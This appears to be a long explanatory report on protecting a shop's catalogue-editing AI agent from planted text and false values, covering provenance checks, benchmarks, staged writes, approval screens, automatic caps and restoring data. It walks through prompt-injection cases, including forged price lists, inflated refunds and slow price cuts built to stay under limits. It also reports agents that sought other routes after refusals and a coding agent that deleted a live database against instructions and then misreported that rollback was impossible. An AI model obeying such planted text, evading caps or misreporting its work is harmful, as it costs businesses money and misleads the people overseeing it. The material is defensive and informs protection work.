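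Labels also have to stay with the data through the steps between its source and the agent's write. *SPA* (2026), another system of this kind, treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, so an attacker can't make a claim look trusted by having a model rewrite it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats any value whose source it can't identify as hostile. The longest step is usually storage in the database. FIDES labels the data that a tool writes as well as the data it reads, but an ordinary catalogue doesn't store labels, so an agent that reads it a week later has none to check. Similarly, if a shop labels its whole order database as trusted, that label also covers the delivery notes that customers type at checkout.

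FIDES allows an exception when the second model can return only yes or no. An attacker then controls a single bit of information, and a company may decide to let a consequential action depend on that bit. This works well for a question such as whether a review mentions the wrong voltage. But one bit is also enough to approve or deny a refund, and in one of the Amazon benchmark's cases, a dispute over a camera, the seller wants the platform to deny a refund of $2,799.99.

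With its policies enforced, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Using OpenAI's older o1 model, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. But AgentDojo's attacks are mostly planted instructions, and its users usually say exactly what they want done.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, which leads to duplicated and inconsistent rules in a company with hundreds of connections. They work for a security vendor and offer little data. Their concern is still reasonable, although a kitchen shop with three tools could write its policies in a day.

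### How the controls did against false values

The Amazon benchmark measures task tampering. Zhang and colleagues designed 111 cases and kept 90 after two people checked each one. The cases cover a company's internal assistant, a bot that maintains a software project, and a marketplace agent that settles disputes between buyers and sellers. In each case, the user's request makes clear which source should decide the outcome, such as the platform's order record in the refund case.

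Each case has several versions of the planted text, all aimed at the same harmful result. The buyer can simply demand $1,074.99, cite an invented policy about repair costs, or misstate what the order record authorises. Each approach has up to three wordings, and one further text combines them, which gives 1,433 attacked runs for each model and defence. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, along with GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

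With no defence, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded, averaged over the models. The table also shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as outside data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Progent | Checks each call against a policy for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% |
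| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| ARGUS | Requires evidence in support of each change | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT, full version | Removes suspect text and checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| DRIFT, removal only | Removes suspect text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | Checks the source of important values | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL nearly eliminated the attacks, but its agents failed at most of their work. In the marketplace cases, which are the closest to a shop, they completed only 5.8% of normal tasks. Choi and colleagues had measured 36.5% for the strictest version on AgentDojo. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since a planning model that can't see the records does reasonably well when the user has spelled out the job but badly when the answer depends on what the records contain. The results also come from Amazon's own adaptation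 of CaMeL, with policies that Amazon wrote, so they are a poor guide to a shop that applies provenance checks to one or two fields.

Removing suspect text appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, because it cut the attack success rate by more than half without reducing the agents' performance in normal work. It worked much better against demands than against false statements. Only 2.4% of the attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded, compared with 12.1% of those that misstated the facts. The filter removes text that tries to redirect the agent, but a false fact often reads like the rest of the evidence. In the camera dispute with no defence, a plain demand to deny the refund succeeded against none of the five models, while an invented report from a service centre succeeded against three.

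### Why a permitted call can carry a false value

Progent lowered the attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%, a difference small enough to be chance, and left a quarter of normal tasks undone. For each task, it uses a language model to write a policy that restricts which tools the agent may call and the form of their arguments. In the refund case, the policy has to allow the refund tool because the task is to pay a refund. A call for $1,074.99 differs from a call for $899.99 only in the amount, and nobody can write the correct amount into the policy beforehand because the agent learns it only when it opens the order.

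Zhang and colleagues examined the harmful calls that agents running on two models attempted under Progent and the full version of DRIFT. The defences blocked 11 of the 173 calls, all through checks on the arguments. The checks on tool names, call order and whether a call fitted the task blocked none.

Numerical limits would have helped in some of these cases, such as the inflated refund. But in 38 of the 90 cases the harm was in free text, such as a false statement in an email the agent wrote, where those limits don't apply.

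The benchmark also gives some evidence that models will improve. The attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against its successor, Sonnet 4.5. When the instructions explained which sources to trust in a conflict, Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to 2.8%, and it still completed 97.4% of its tasks under attack. A shop has good reason to add such a paragraph to its agent's instructions, since doing so is free. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result may overstate how well this works, because the instructions state the principle they used to build the cases. Even at 2.8%, about 40 of the 1,433 attacks succeeded, and someone wrote all the attack texts in advance without seeing how the agent responded.

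As a defence, they suggest that a program accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, describes a system close to this. Before the agent starts, the system uses the user's request to work out where each value in each expected call should come from. The source may be a fixed value in the request, a named field in an earlier result, or a whole document in which the exact value isn't known yet. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks its values against these sources. In the refund example, the amount would have to match the field in the order record, and $1,074.99 wouldn't.

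On AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way, SIEVE limited attack success to 5.94% and completed 97.5% of normal tasks. That is far more than CaMeL's agents completed in Amazon's tests, though the two benchmarks use different tasks and models. Part of the gain comes from SIEVE not automatically blocking a call when a value doesn't match. Instead, it calculates a score, with 70% of the weight on a language model's judgement, and approves the call, blocks it or asks the user. In the tests, a simulated user answered those questions. A shop that wants a firm rule could reject every refund that differs from the order record and have a clerk help customers who are owed something else.

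## Reviewing, delaying and stopping bulk changes

Most of the limits above check one edit at a time, so they can miss an attack made up of edits that each look fine. If planted text leads the larger shop's agent to cut every price by 3%, none of the new prices falls below a floor. Anyone who saw the edits side by side would notice that thousands of prices had dropped by the same percentage on the same day. To catch this, a person or a program has to review the whole batch before it takes effect.

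### From a draft to full release

A staged write is a change that waits in a draft or queue and has no effect until someone releases it. Suppose an attacker has broken into the kettle supplier's mailbox, so the email passes every check on its source. The attached price list covers all 40 of the supplier's products and gives the kettle's cost as 1.43. With staged writes, the list goes through five steps:

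1. The agent enters 40 new costs in a draft, and the pricing program adds the markup there. The website and the feeds read only the live catalogue, so nobody can buy a kettle for 2.00 yet.
2. A program compares the draft with the live catalogue and lists every difference. The kettle's new price stands out. So would an edit that has nothing to do with price lists, such as a rewritten description.
3. Automatic checks run on the whole draft. A comparison with the last paid invoice catches the kettle. A check on the size of the batch would catch a different attack, in which a single review leads to 12,000 price changes.
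4. The shop releases a few of the changes, say 4 of the 40, and watches the orders for some hours.
5. If nothing odd happens, the shop releases the rest.

The trial release in step 4 is good at catching errors that affect every record in the same way, such as a price list in the wrong currency, but poor at catching a single false value. If the shop picks the four products at random, the kettle has a one in ten chance of being among them. If it isn't, the trial goes smoothly and the kettle goes on sale for 2.00 with the rest. The shop would do better to start with the products whose prices change most, and to limit how many of each it sells during the trial.

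A 3% price cut could go unnoticed even in a large trial. If the larger shop tries the new prices on a tenth of its sales, the trial normally covers about 720 items a day. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 27 (the square root of 720), or nearly 4%, so if the lower prices bring in 5% more orders, the shop can't distinguish that from an ordinary good day.

Waiting also costs money when the price list is genuine. Suppose the supplier has raised its prices by 5%, so the kettle should sell for 20.99. Each day of delay costs the shop about 1.00 per kettle, or 10 a day. If all 40 products sell as well as the kettle, the delay costs about 400 a day. Selling 500 kettles in a day at the false price of 2.00 costs about 6,200. Holding every price list for a day therefore saves money only if at least one in about 15 is false, and false lists are surely rarer than that. Holding only changes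 of more than 20% costs almost nothing and still catches the false kettle price.

The agent also must not have edit rights to the live catalogue, because with them, planted text can lead it to skip the draft and change the catalogue directly.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs between an agent and its tools and holds back the effects of everything the agent does until the task ends. Changes to local files go into a private copy, which the agent can read back as if it had saved them. Anything that would leave the system, such as a message or a request to an outside service, waits in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each change came from. At the end of the task, it checks the changes together, then either applies them and sends what is in the outbox, or discards everything.

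One test case resembles a bulk deletion from the shop's catalogue. An agent runs a cleanup command in a folder where it is allowed to delete files. A control that checks only the location would permit this. Cordon counts the deletions, finds more than the policy allows, and discards the changes before any file is deleted.

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that end in a harmful action, such as leaking a password or deleting many files. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The test favoured Cordon, because Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that its rules cover. They also used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tasks didn't include plausible false values, such as a kettle cost of 1.43, which Cordon would let through unless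 the shop had written a rule against it.

Cordon slowed the agent moderately. When the reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55. The agent did about as well on ordinary customer-service tasks with Cordon as without it.

If another company hosts the shop's catalogue, Cordon would probably treat each price change as a request to an outside service and hold it in the outbox. The agent would then get the old price if it looked up the kettle again, and might try to enter the new one a second time. Cordon can't undo a request once it has left the outbox, and it can't control tools whose effects it doesn't detect.

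In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study of why long-running agents fail, Wang, Wen and colleagues compare Cordon with other recovery systems, most of which try to reverse or offset an action after it has happened. Where a company can postpone the action, staging removes the need to undo it. But they note that Cordon still depends on having the right checks and on someone to approve what leaves the outbox.

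### Why people approve harmful requests

The most common way to have a person check an agent's actions before they take effect is to ask for approval of each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds approval requests in 15 commercial systems, most of which ask about one command or call at a time. This doesn't work for a bulk change, because a clerk who took 16 seconds over each of 12,000 price changes would need more than 53 hours. Some systems instead ask for one decision on a group of related actions or on the agent's whole plan.

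People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and finds that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. Some had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software developers handle permission requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent.

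Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One developer in that study refused several requests, and the agent kept looking for another way to do the same thing. If a clerk rejects a price cut, the shop should end the run, or the agent might create a discount code instead.

People often approve bad requests even when they read them. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents asked for permission to do things beyond their task, and participants approved between 40% and 67% of these requests, depending on the group. The groups saw different mixes of requests, so the difference in approval rates is weak evidence about which way of setting permissions is best.

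Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better screen helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, on one of four screens:

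| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

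Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Reviewers did better with the last screen, which added a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", than with the plain log, but the difference could be due to chance. On harmful requests that depended on several steps, they did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30.

A clerk would probably do worse than these volunteers, because half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, while a shop might receive 999 genuine price lists in a row. Reviewers can also feel confident when they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular mistake.

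Hossain and colleagues also tested the program that supplied the facts for their screens without human reviewers. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. So a program should enforce any rule the shop can state precisely, such as a price floor, and the clerk should see only the cases that no rule settles.

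### What the clerk should see

If the agent writes the summary for the clerk, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. The clerk might read "Routine update of 40 supplier costs, all within the normal range". The agent may not even be lying on the attacker's instructions, because forged data in its prompt could have misled it too. Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the draft, the live catalogue and the shop's other records. For the kettle supplier's price list, it might contain this:

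| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent was supposed to do | Enter new wholesale costs for one supplier | The shop's own settings |
| Where the values came from | Email from the supplier's usual address, with a link to the original | Mail system |
| Size of the change | 40 products; none outside this supplier's range | Draft |
| Largest changes | Kettle: 19.99 to 2.00, down 90% | Draft and live catalogue |
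| Independent evidence | Last paid invoice for the kettle: 14.28 | Accounts |
| Consequence | A loss of 12.28 on each kettle at the last paid cost | Draft and accounts |
| What the shop can't undo | Orders placed at the new price; the marketplace copies it at 9:45 | Feed schedule |

The review screen has to list the largest changes first, because in alphabetical order the kettle could be on the second page. For a 3% cut, the screen also needs a total, because no single line looks alarming. It could show "All 6,000 prices fall, and the shop earns $360 an hour less at normal sales."

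The screen should also show when there is nothing to check against. If the shop has never bought a product before, there is no earlier invoice to compare, and a blank line could look like a passed check. Hossain and colleagues keep "unknown" separate from both "allowed" and "violation", and their program blocks unknown cases when it controls the action.

The approval has to apply to exactly the batch the clerk saw. Wang and colleagues describe a gap between check and action, in which a person approves one set of values and the software carries out another. The shop can close this gap by computing a fingerprint of the draft when the clerk opens it. If any value changes later, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the clerk has to approve the batch again.

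Adding a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer looks at different evidence. The chance that two checks both miss a false price list is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it when the first has. Suppose each check misses one false list in five. If their errors are independent, both miss one in 25. If both just read the supplier's email, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed, so together they still miss nearly one in five. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of AI programs that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the programs used a source they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes was as safe as the best voting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the voting rule.

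### Checking only the steps that change data

Reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense for them to focus on the steps that matter most. *SABER*, an Amazon study by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), measured how much different steps mattered when agents handled customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated online shop. It compared each run with a successful one. Steps that changed data made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, but each extra or missing one lowered the odds of completing the task by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and setting. Each extra or missing step that only looked something up lowered the odds by 1% to 19%.

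With Claude Sonnet 4 in the online shop, one deviation in a data-changing step cut the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by 92%. If the agent would otherwise succeed four times out of five, its odds fall from 4 to 0.32, or about one success in four attempts. Part of this effect is built into the test, because the benchmark scores a run by the final state of the database. An extra edit usually leaves that state wrong, whereas a lookup doesn't change the database.

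SABER, a safeguard for AI agents, asks the user to confirm each step that changes data and lets lookups go ahead. This interrupts the user in about one of every six turns. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before each such step. On a corrected version of the online shop tasks, an open-weight Qwen model completed 66.9% without either measure, 80.5% with confirmation alone and 77.7% with both. The reminders therefore did not help there, although they did on the airline tasks. Stronger models gained less. In the online shop, GPT-5 went from 81.4% to 83.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

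These results are about ordinary mistakes, with no planted text, and the user who confirmed each step was a language model that knew what the customer wanted. SABER also has a model write the confirmation request, which should be avoided when there is an attacker. Its lookups aren't harmless in that case either, because they can bring planted text into the prompt.

These numbers overstate how much attention the kitchen shop would save, because its agent mostly changes data. A price list with 40 products leads to 40 edits. The shop can still benefit by letting the agent read and calculate freely, then reviewing the 40 edits as one batch.

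### Automatic stops

An automatic stop is a rule outside the agent that halts the agent's writes when a limit is crossed. It works at any hour and, unlike a clerk's review, isn't affected by fatigue. Three useful limits for a catalogue are the number of records changed per hour, the total value of the changes, and how far each price moves from its past level.

Stockbrokers in the US have had to use limits like these for years. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders to a stock exchange. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2010 and it took effect in 2011. The proposal, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), lists mistaken orders caused by "computer malfunction or human error" among the risks. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires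 controls that reject orders before they reach the market if they:

- would take the broker or a customer past a credit or capital limit set in advance, counting all orders together
- exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges that it had broken this rule. The exclusive control requirement mainly keeps customers who send orders through a broker's connection from setting their own financial limits. Likewise, neither the shop's agent nor the company that supplies it should be able to raise the caps.

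Having a rule doesn't ensure that its limits are good. *Market Access Rule*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, lists common failings. Some firms set unreasonable thresholds, and others excluded certain types of order from their price controls. The shop would make the second mistake if it capped price changes but not discount codes. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* recommends adding up limits across accounts and systems, and having a clear procedure for changing a threshold during the day. Adding up limits matters if the shop gives its agent a separate account for each supplier, because a cap of 600 changes per account allows 6,000 changes across ten accounts.

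### One set of caps, three attacks

Suppose the larger shop, which sells 300 items an hour at $40, has 6,000 products that sell equally well. Each product then sells 0.05 units an hour. The shop sets three caps on its agent:

- It may change at most 600 products an hour.
- No price may be more than 20% away from the product's median price over the last 90 days.
- The total value changed in a day, V, may not exceed $300.

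The shop calculates V = Σ q × |p′ − p|, where q is the number of units of a product it normally sells per hour, p is the old price and p′ is the new one. V measures how much the changes would move hourly revenue at normal sales, so $300 is 2.5% of the shop's usual $12,000. The table shows where each cap would halt an agent that changes one product at a time:

| Attack | 600 products an hour | 20% from past price | $300 total value a day |
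|---|---|---|---|
| Every price cut to $4 | After 600 products | Before the first change | After 166 products |
| Every price cut by 3% | After 600 products | Never | After 5,000 products |
| 3% cut, 500 products a day for 12 days | Never | Never | Never |

The caps have to count records rather than calls, or a single bulk update would get through. When a cap is reached, the agent's account should lose its right to edit, and a person should get a phone call rather than an email, since Knight's 97 emails went unread. An attacker could also trigger a stop to freeze the shop's prices, so it is better to suspend only the task or supplier involved, and the whole catalogue only if the shop-wide total has been reached.

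The slow attack stays well under every cap. Each day's changes total $30, a tenth of the limit. If lower prices bring in no extra buyers, the shop loses $720 on the first day, $1,440 on the second, and $56,160 over the 12 days. After that it loses $8,640 a day until someone notices.

The shop can make this harder by capping the running total of q × (p₀ − p′) across all products, where p₀ is the price at the start of the month. Genuine increases and cuts partly cancel out, but an attacker's small cuts keep adding up. With a limit of $150, the agent would stop at the start of the sixth day, after the shop had lost $10,800.

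The attacker can respond by cutting every price by only 1%. The running total is then $120, which is under the limit, and the shop loses $86,400 over 30 days. A limit of D dollars an hour allows a loss of up to D × T over T hours, or more if genuine price increases offset some of the cuts. At $150 an hour, that is $108,000 over 30 days. Lowering the limit to $50 reduces this to $36,000, but then a genuine 10% sale on 250 of the 6,000 products would reach the limit.

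## Restoring altered data

Some false values will get past every limit and review, so a shop also needs a way to restore the correct ones. This is difficult mainly because people keep editing the catalogue after an attack. Suppose planted text leads the larger shop's agent to cut 5,000 of its 6,000 prices by 3% at 10:00, so that a $40 item sells for $38.80. At 10:40, staff who haven't noticed raise 40 of those prices to $42 because a supplier has started charging more. Someone discovers the false prices shortly before noon.

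The shop has a snapshot (a saved copy of the catalogue) from 9:59. If it restores that copy at noon, 4,960 prices are right again, but the 40 prices that staff have since raised fall back to $40. This is a later-writer conflict, in which restoring the old value erases someone's legitimate later change. Staff could easily miss the error, because $40 was the normal price until that morning.

### Four ways to get the old prices

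A full backup is a copy of the whole database, typically made once a night. Restoring it erases every change made since. If the larger shop makes its copy at 2:00 and keeps orders in the same database as prices, restoring that copy at noon deletes ten hours of orders, for about 3,000 items.

A point-in-time restore loses less data. The database keeps a log of every change since the last backup, and the restore program loads the backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as 9:59. The shop still loses the orders from the two hours before noon, which cover about 600 items. It can keep those orders by loading the restored copy alongside the live database and copying the 5,000 old prices from it.

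A row history keeps earlier versions of each record, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Staff can use it to restore individual records without changing the others. The history takes up storage space and covers only the fields that someone chose to track. If it covers prices but not discount codes, staff can't use it to restore codes that an attack changed.

The fourth method reverses only what the agent did, using a log of its writes.

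| Method | What the shop needs beforehand | What it loses by restoring at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Full backup | A copy from 2:00 | All work since 2:00 |
| Point-in-time restore | A backup and a complete change log | All work since 9:59 |
| Row history | Earlier versions of every field the agent can edit | Nothing, if staff pick the right rows and versions |
| Reversal of the agent's writes | The old and new value of each write | Possibly the agent's genuine edits, and later edits by staff |

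The shop has to keep its backups for longer than an attack can go unnoticed. In the earlier example, a 3% price cut went unnoticed for 30 days. If the shop had deleted its backups after 14 days, every remaining copy would have contained the false prices.

A shop that rents its catalogue software may be able to restore data only with the tools its provider offers, because the provider runs the database. A recycle bin, for instance, can bring back a deleted product but not a price that the agent overwrote. Before giving an agent edit rights, the shop should change a few test products in bulk and try to undo the change. If that fails, the shop can export the catalogue to a file every night, which at least preserves the old prices.

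### Staff edits made after the attack

To keep the 40 new prices, the shop has to check each record before restoring it. The shop restores the pre-attack price only if the current price matches the one the agent wrote, which means that nobody has changed it since. This restores 4,960 prices and flags the other 40 for a person to review.

Someone has to check later edits because they aren't always right. The staff in the example took $42 from the supplier's new price list. If they had instead added 5% to the price on the screen, they would have entered $40.74, a figure based on the agent's false price.

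Comparing values can also miss a legitimate edit. Suppose a manager decides at 11:00 to run a 3% promotion on 20 products, finds them already at $38.80 and saves them as they are. The restore would then cancel the promotion. A version number that goes up each time someone saves the record would reveal the manager's save.

The check and the write have to happen in a single database command, such as "set the price to $40 where the price is $38.80". Otherwise, a clerk could change the price between the two.

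In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested several ways of undoing an agent's work after someone else had made changes. In one test, an agent edited a text file and a later writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the later change in all four variants of the test. A rule that restored the file only if nobody had changed it after the agent did kept the later change but left the agent's edit in place. A merge program, which compared the saved, altered and current versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the program changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

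Their database tests come closer to the shop's case. With the old value saved, a conditional write restored the record even when someone had since changed a different record. When someone had changed the same record, the command found no match and left the newer value alone. Another test showed that comparing the repaired data with the original would be a poor check on the repair. An agent created a table, someone added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also deleted the new row. The tests used invented data and only two variants of each scenario, and nobody edited anything during a restore.

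The corrected prices still have to reach the shop's other systems. Suppose the marketplace feed sends only products changed since it last ran. If the shop restores records with their old "last changed" times, the feed will skip them, and the marketplace will keep selling at the altered price of $38.80. The shop can avoid this by writing the correct prices back as new edits.

### What to record before each write

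Once the agent has written a new price, the live record no longer holds the old one. The program that carries out the agent's tool calls therefore has to save the old value first. For each write, the log should contain:

- the record and field, with the old and new values
- the time, and the write's place in the sequence
- the agent's account and the run in which it made the change
- the email or review that the agent was processing

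If the agent changes a record twice, the shop has to reverse both writes, starting with the later one. Suppose the agent cuts a price from $40 to $38.80 and then to $37.64. Reversing only the second cut gives $38.80, which is still wrong.

Logging the source of each edit matters because most of the agent's edits are legitimate. If the agent processed 30 genuine price lists that morning, reversing all its edits would undo those updates too. With the source in the log, the shop can reverse only the edits that came from the false email. If the agent works under a manager's account and the log doesn't show which run made each edit, the shop can't even separate the agent's edits from the manager's.

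The log takes up little storage. If each entry takes 500 bytes and the agent changes all 6,000 prices every day, a year of entries comes to about 1.1 gigabytes.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a log automatically. A program between the agent and the database rewrites each command into three. The first saves the rows that the agent is about to change, the second makes the change, and the third records which rows it affected. The database carries out all three or none, so no change is made unless the old values are saved. To undo the agent's work, the system goes through the log in reverse order, restoring the old values and deleting rows that the agent added. It rejects any command it couldn't reverse.

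In 50 database tasks, this made the agent about 3% slower, including the time to save the agent's local files and roll everything back. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model, so a few extra database commands add little delay.

Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works with. That is reasonable for an agent with its own database, but wrong for a shop. If the larger shop wrote back Planarian's saved rows at noon, it would probably erase the 40 staff prices, just as the snapshot did. To avoid this, it would need to add the check that the agent's value is still there.

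### Values calculated from a false one

Restoring the kettle's cost and price in the kitchen shop doesn't repair figures that other programs have already calculated from the altered values. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), by Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu, describes how to trace this kind of damage in a database by following what each transaction read. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one step. It is affected if it read a value written by one of the attacker's transactions or by another affected transaction. The repair undoes the attacker's transactions and the affected ones, and keeps the rest.

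Applied to the Tuesday on which the agent entered a false cost of 1.43, the method gives this:

| Time | What happened | What it read | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent entered the kettle's cost | The impostor's price list | Source of the error |
| 9:01 | The pricing program set the price to 2.00 | The false cost | Yes |
| 9:10 | A clerk corrected the toaster's description | The toaster's record | No |
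| 9:40 | A customer ordered a kettle | The false price | Yes |
| 10:15 | A clerk entered the number of kettles in stock | The shelf | No |
| 18:00 | The forecasting program raised expected sales to 27.5 a day | Tuesday's orders | Yes |

The kettle's stock count stays because the clerk counted the shelf and used nothing from the catalogue. Restoring the whole kettle record would have lost that count.

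Undoing an affected step can leave data missing. If the shop deletes the false price of 2.00, the kettle has no price until the pricing program runs again. To avoid this, Warp, a 2011 research system for web applications, returns the affected parts of the database to an earlier state and then reruns the legitimate requests that came afterwards.

Rerunning the pricing program produces 19.99 once it has the right cost. Before rerunning the forecast, someone has to replace Tuesday's sales with a normal figure of 10. Customers really did order 500 kettles that day, so the program would otherwise arrive at 27.5 a day again. Orders need different treatment because the customer has already agreed to the price.

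Tracing which edits an attack affected requires a record of what each step read, but ordinary database logs usually record only what it wrote. Agents make tracing harder because anything in the prompt may have influenced an edit. Suppose an agent handles 40 emails in one session and the third is fraudulent. The edits from the 37 later emails are suspect too. If the agent started a fresh prompt for each email, only the edits from the third would be suspect.

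Rerunning an agent is also less reliable than rerunning a program. Wang and colleagues note that the model generates each request anew, so a second attempt may differ from the first in content and form. A newsletter agent may pick different products the second time even if its data is now correct, so a person should probably check the result.

Some agents also keep notes between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that correcting a fact rarely leads to a review of the summaries made from it. A customer-service agent that noted on Tuesday that the kettle costs 2.00 could repeat that price a week after the catalogue has been corrected, so the trace has to include agents' notes.

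### Keeping backups and logs out of reach

An agent that can edit the log can destroy the evidence of an attack, and one that can delete backups can make the damage permanent. One planted text in Forcepoint's collection contained instructions for AI agents to delete files that were apparently backups. An agent can also delete backups by mistake. The program that carries out the tool calls should write the log, under an account that the agent can't use. Backups should be kept in separate storage where nobody can delete a copy before a set date.

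The agent shouldn't be able to start a restore either. In Guo and colleagues' system, users, the surrounding software and the agent can all roll back to an earlier state. This helps the agent recover from its mistakes, and they report large gains in a Mario game, where the agent could return to a point before it died. But if an agent manages a shop's prices, planted text could lead it to roll back a genuine price increase.

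Another reason to have people handle restores is that an agent can be wrong about whether a restore will work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Lemkin, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no more changes, then told him that Replit's rollback function couldn't recover the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

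The agent produced its answer by predicting likely text, so it was not a reliable report on the database. If Lemkin had relied on it, he might have given up on data that was still there. It may be more dangerous for an agent to wrongly say that it has restored everything, because that gives people a reason to stop looking. The shop should practise on a test copy to find out what it can restore, and confirm a repair by comparing the live records with the log.

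### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

A company can also decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone, based on whether the company could undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that how hard it is to undo an agent's work depends on the actions available to the agent, not on how capable it is. Even a better model can't unsend a delivered email. Undoing the work becomes easier only if the tools change or the irreversible steps are postponed. The paper's examples of irreversible actions include deleting unique data without a backup, so backing up the data first makes the deletion reversible.

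Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. They applied them to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Meaning | May the agent act alone? | Tools | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Yes | 333 | Look up a price |
| R1 | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | Yes, but it reports afterwards | 31 | Edit a draft description |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known cost | Only with approval or within a budget | 18 | Book a delivery that the shop can cancel for a fee |
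| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an outside process | Only with approval each time | 39 | Change a user's permissions |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | No | 115 | Email a customer |

The examples in the last column are illustrations. An action counts as R1 only if the earlier state is on record in full, the agent's account can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A price change in the live catalogue fails the third condition as soon as a customer sees it. The shop can still restore the old price, but that doesn't undo what happened in the meantime.

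Waghmare and Sufi then checked what their rule would have done in 2,158 recorded runs of an agent in simulated workplaces and customer-service desks. The rule requires a person's approval before any action in R2, R3 or R4. If the agent has already read data in a session, the rule also treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Planted text achieved the attacker's goal in 47 of the runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have paused all 29. A simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have paused 18. The difference comes entirely from counting a web page visit as a possible data leak. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reading, their rule also paused only 18. All 11 extra cases took place in a simulated Slack workspace, so they are weak evidence about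 false prices, which any rule that pauses writes would pause.

In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule asked for approval about 1.6 times per run, almost the same as the simpler rule. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request for approval. Pausing for approval also doesn't always prevent an attack, since people often approve harmful requests.

The classification is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample while he could see AI suggestions. His ratings matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases. Where they differed, he nearly always judged the action harder to undo. All the recorded runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than a year old. A recording also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The study therefore doesn't establish that the rule reduces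 harm in a real company.

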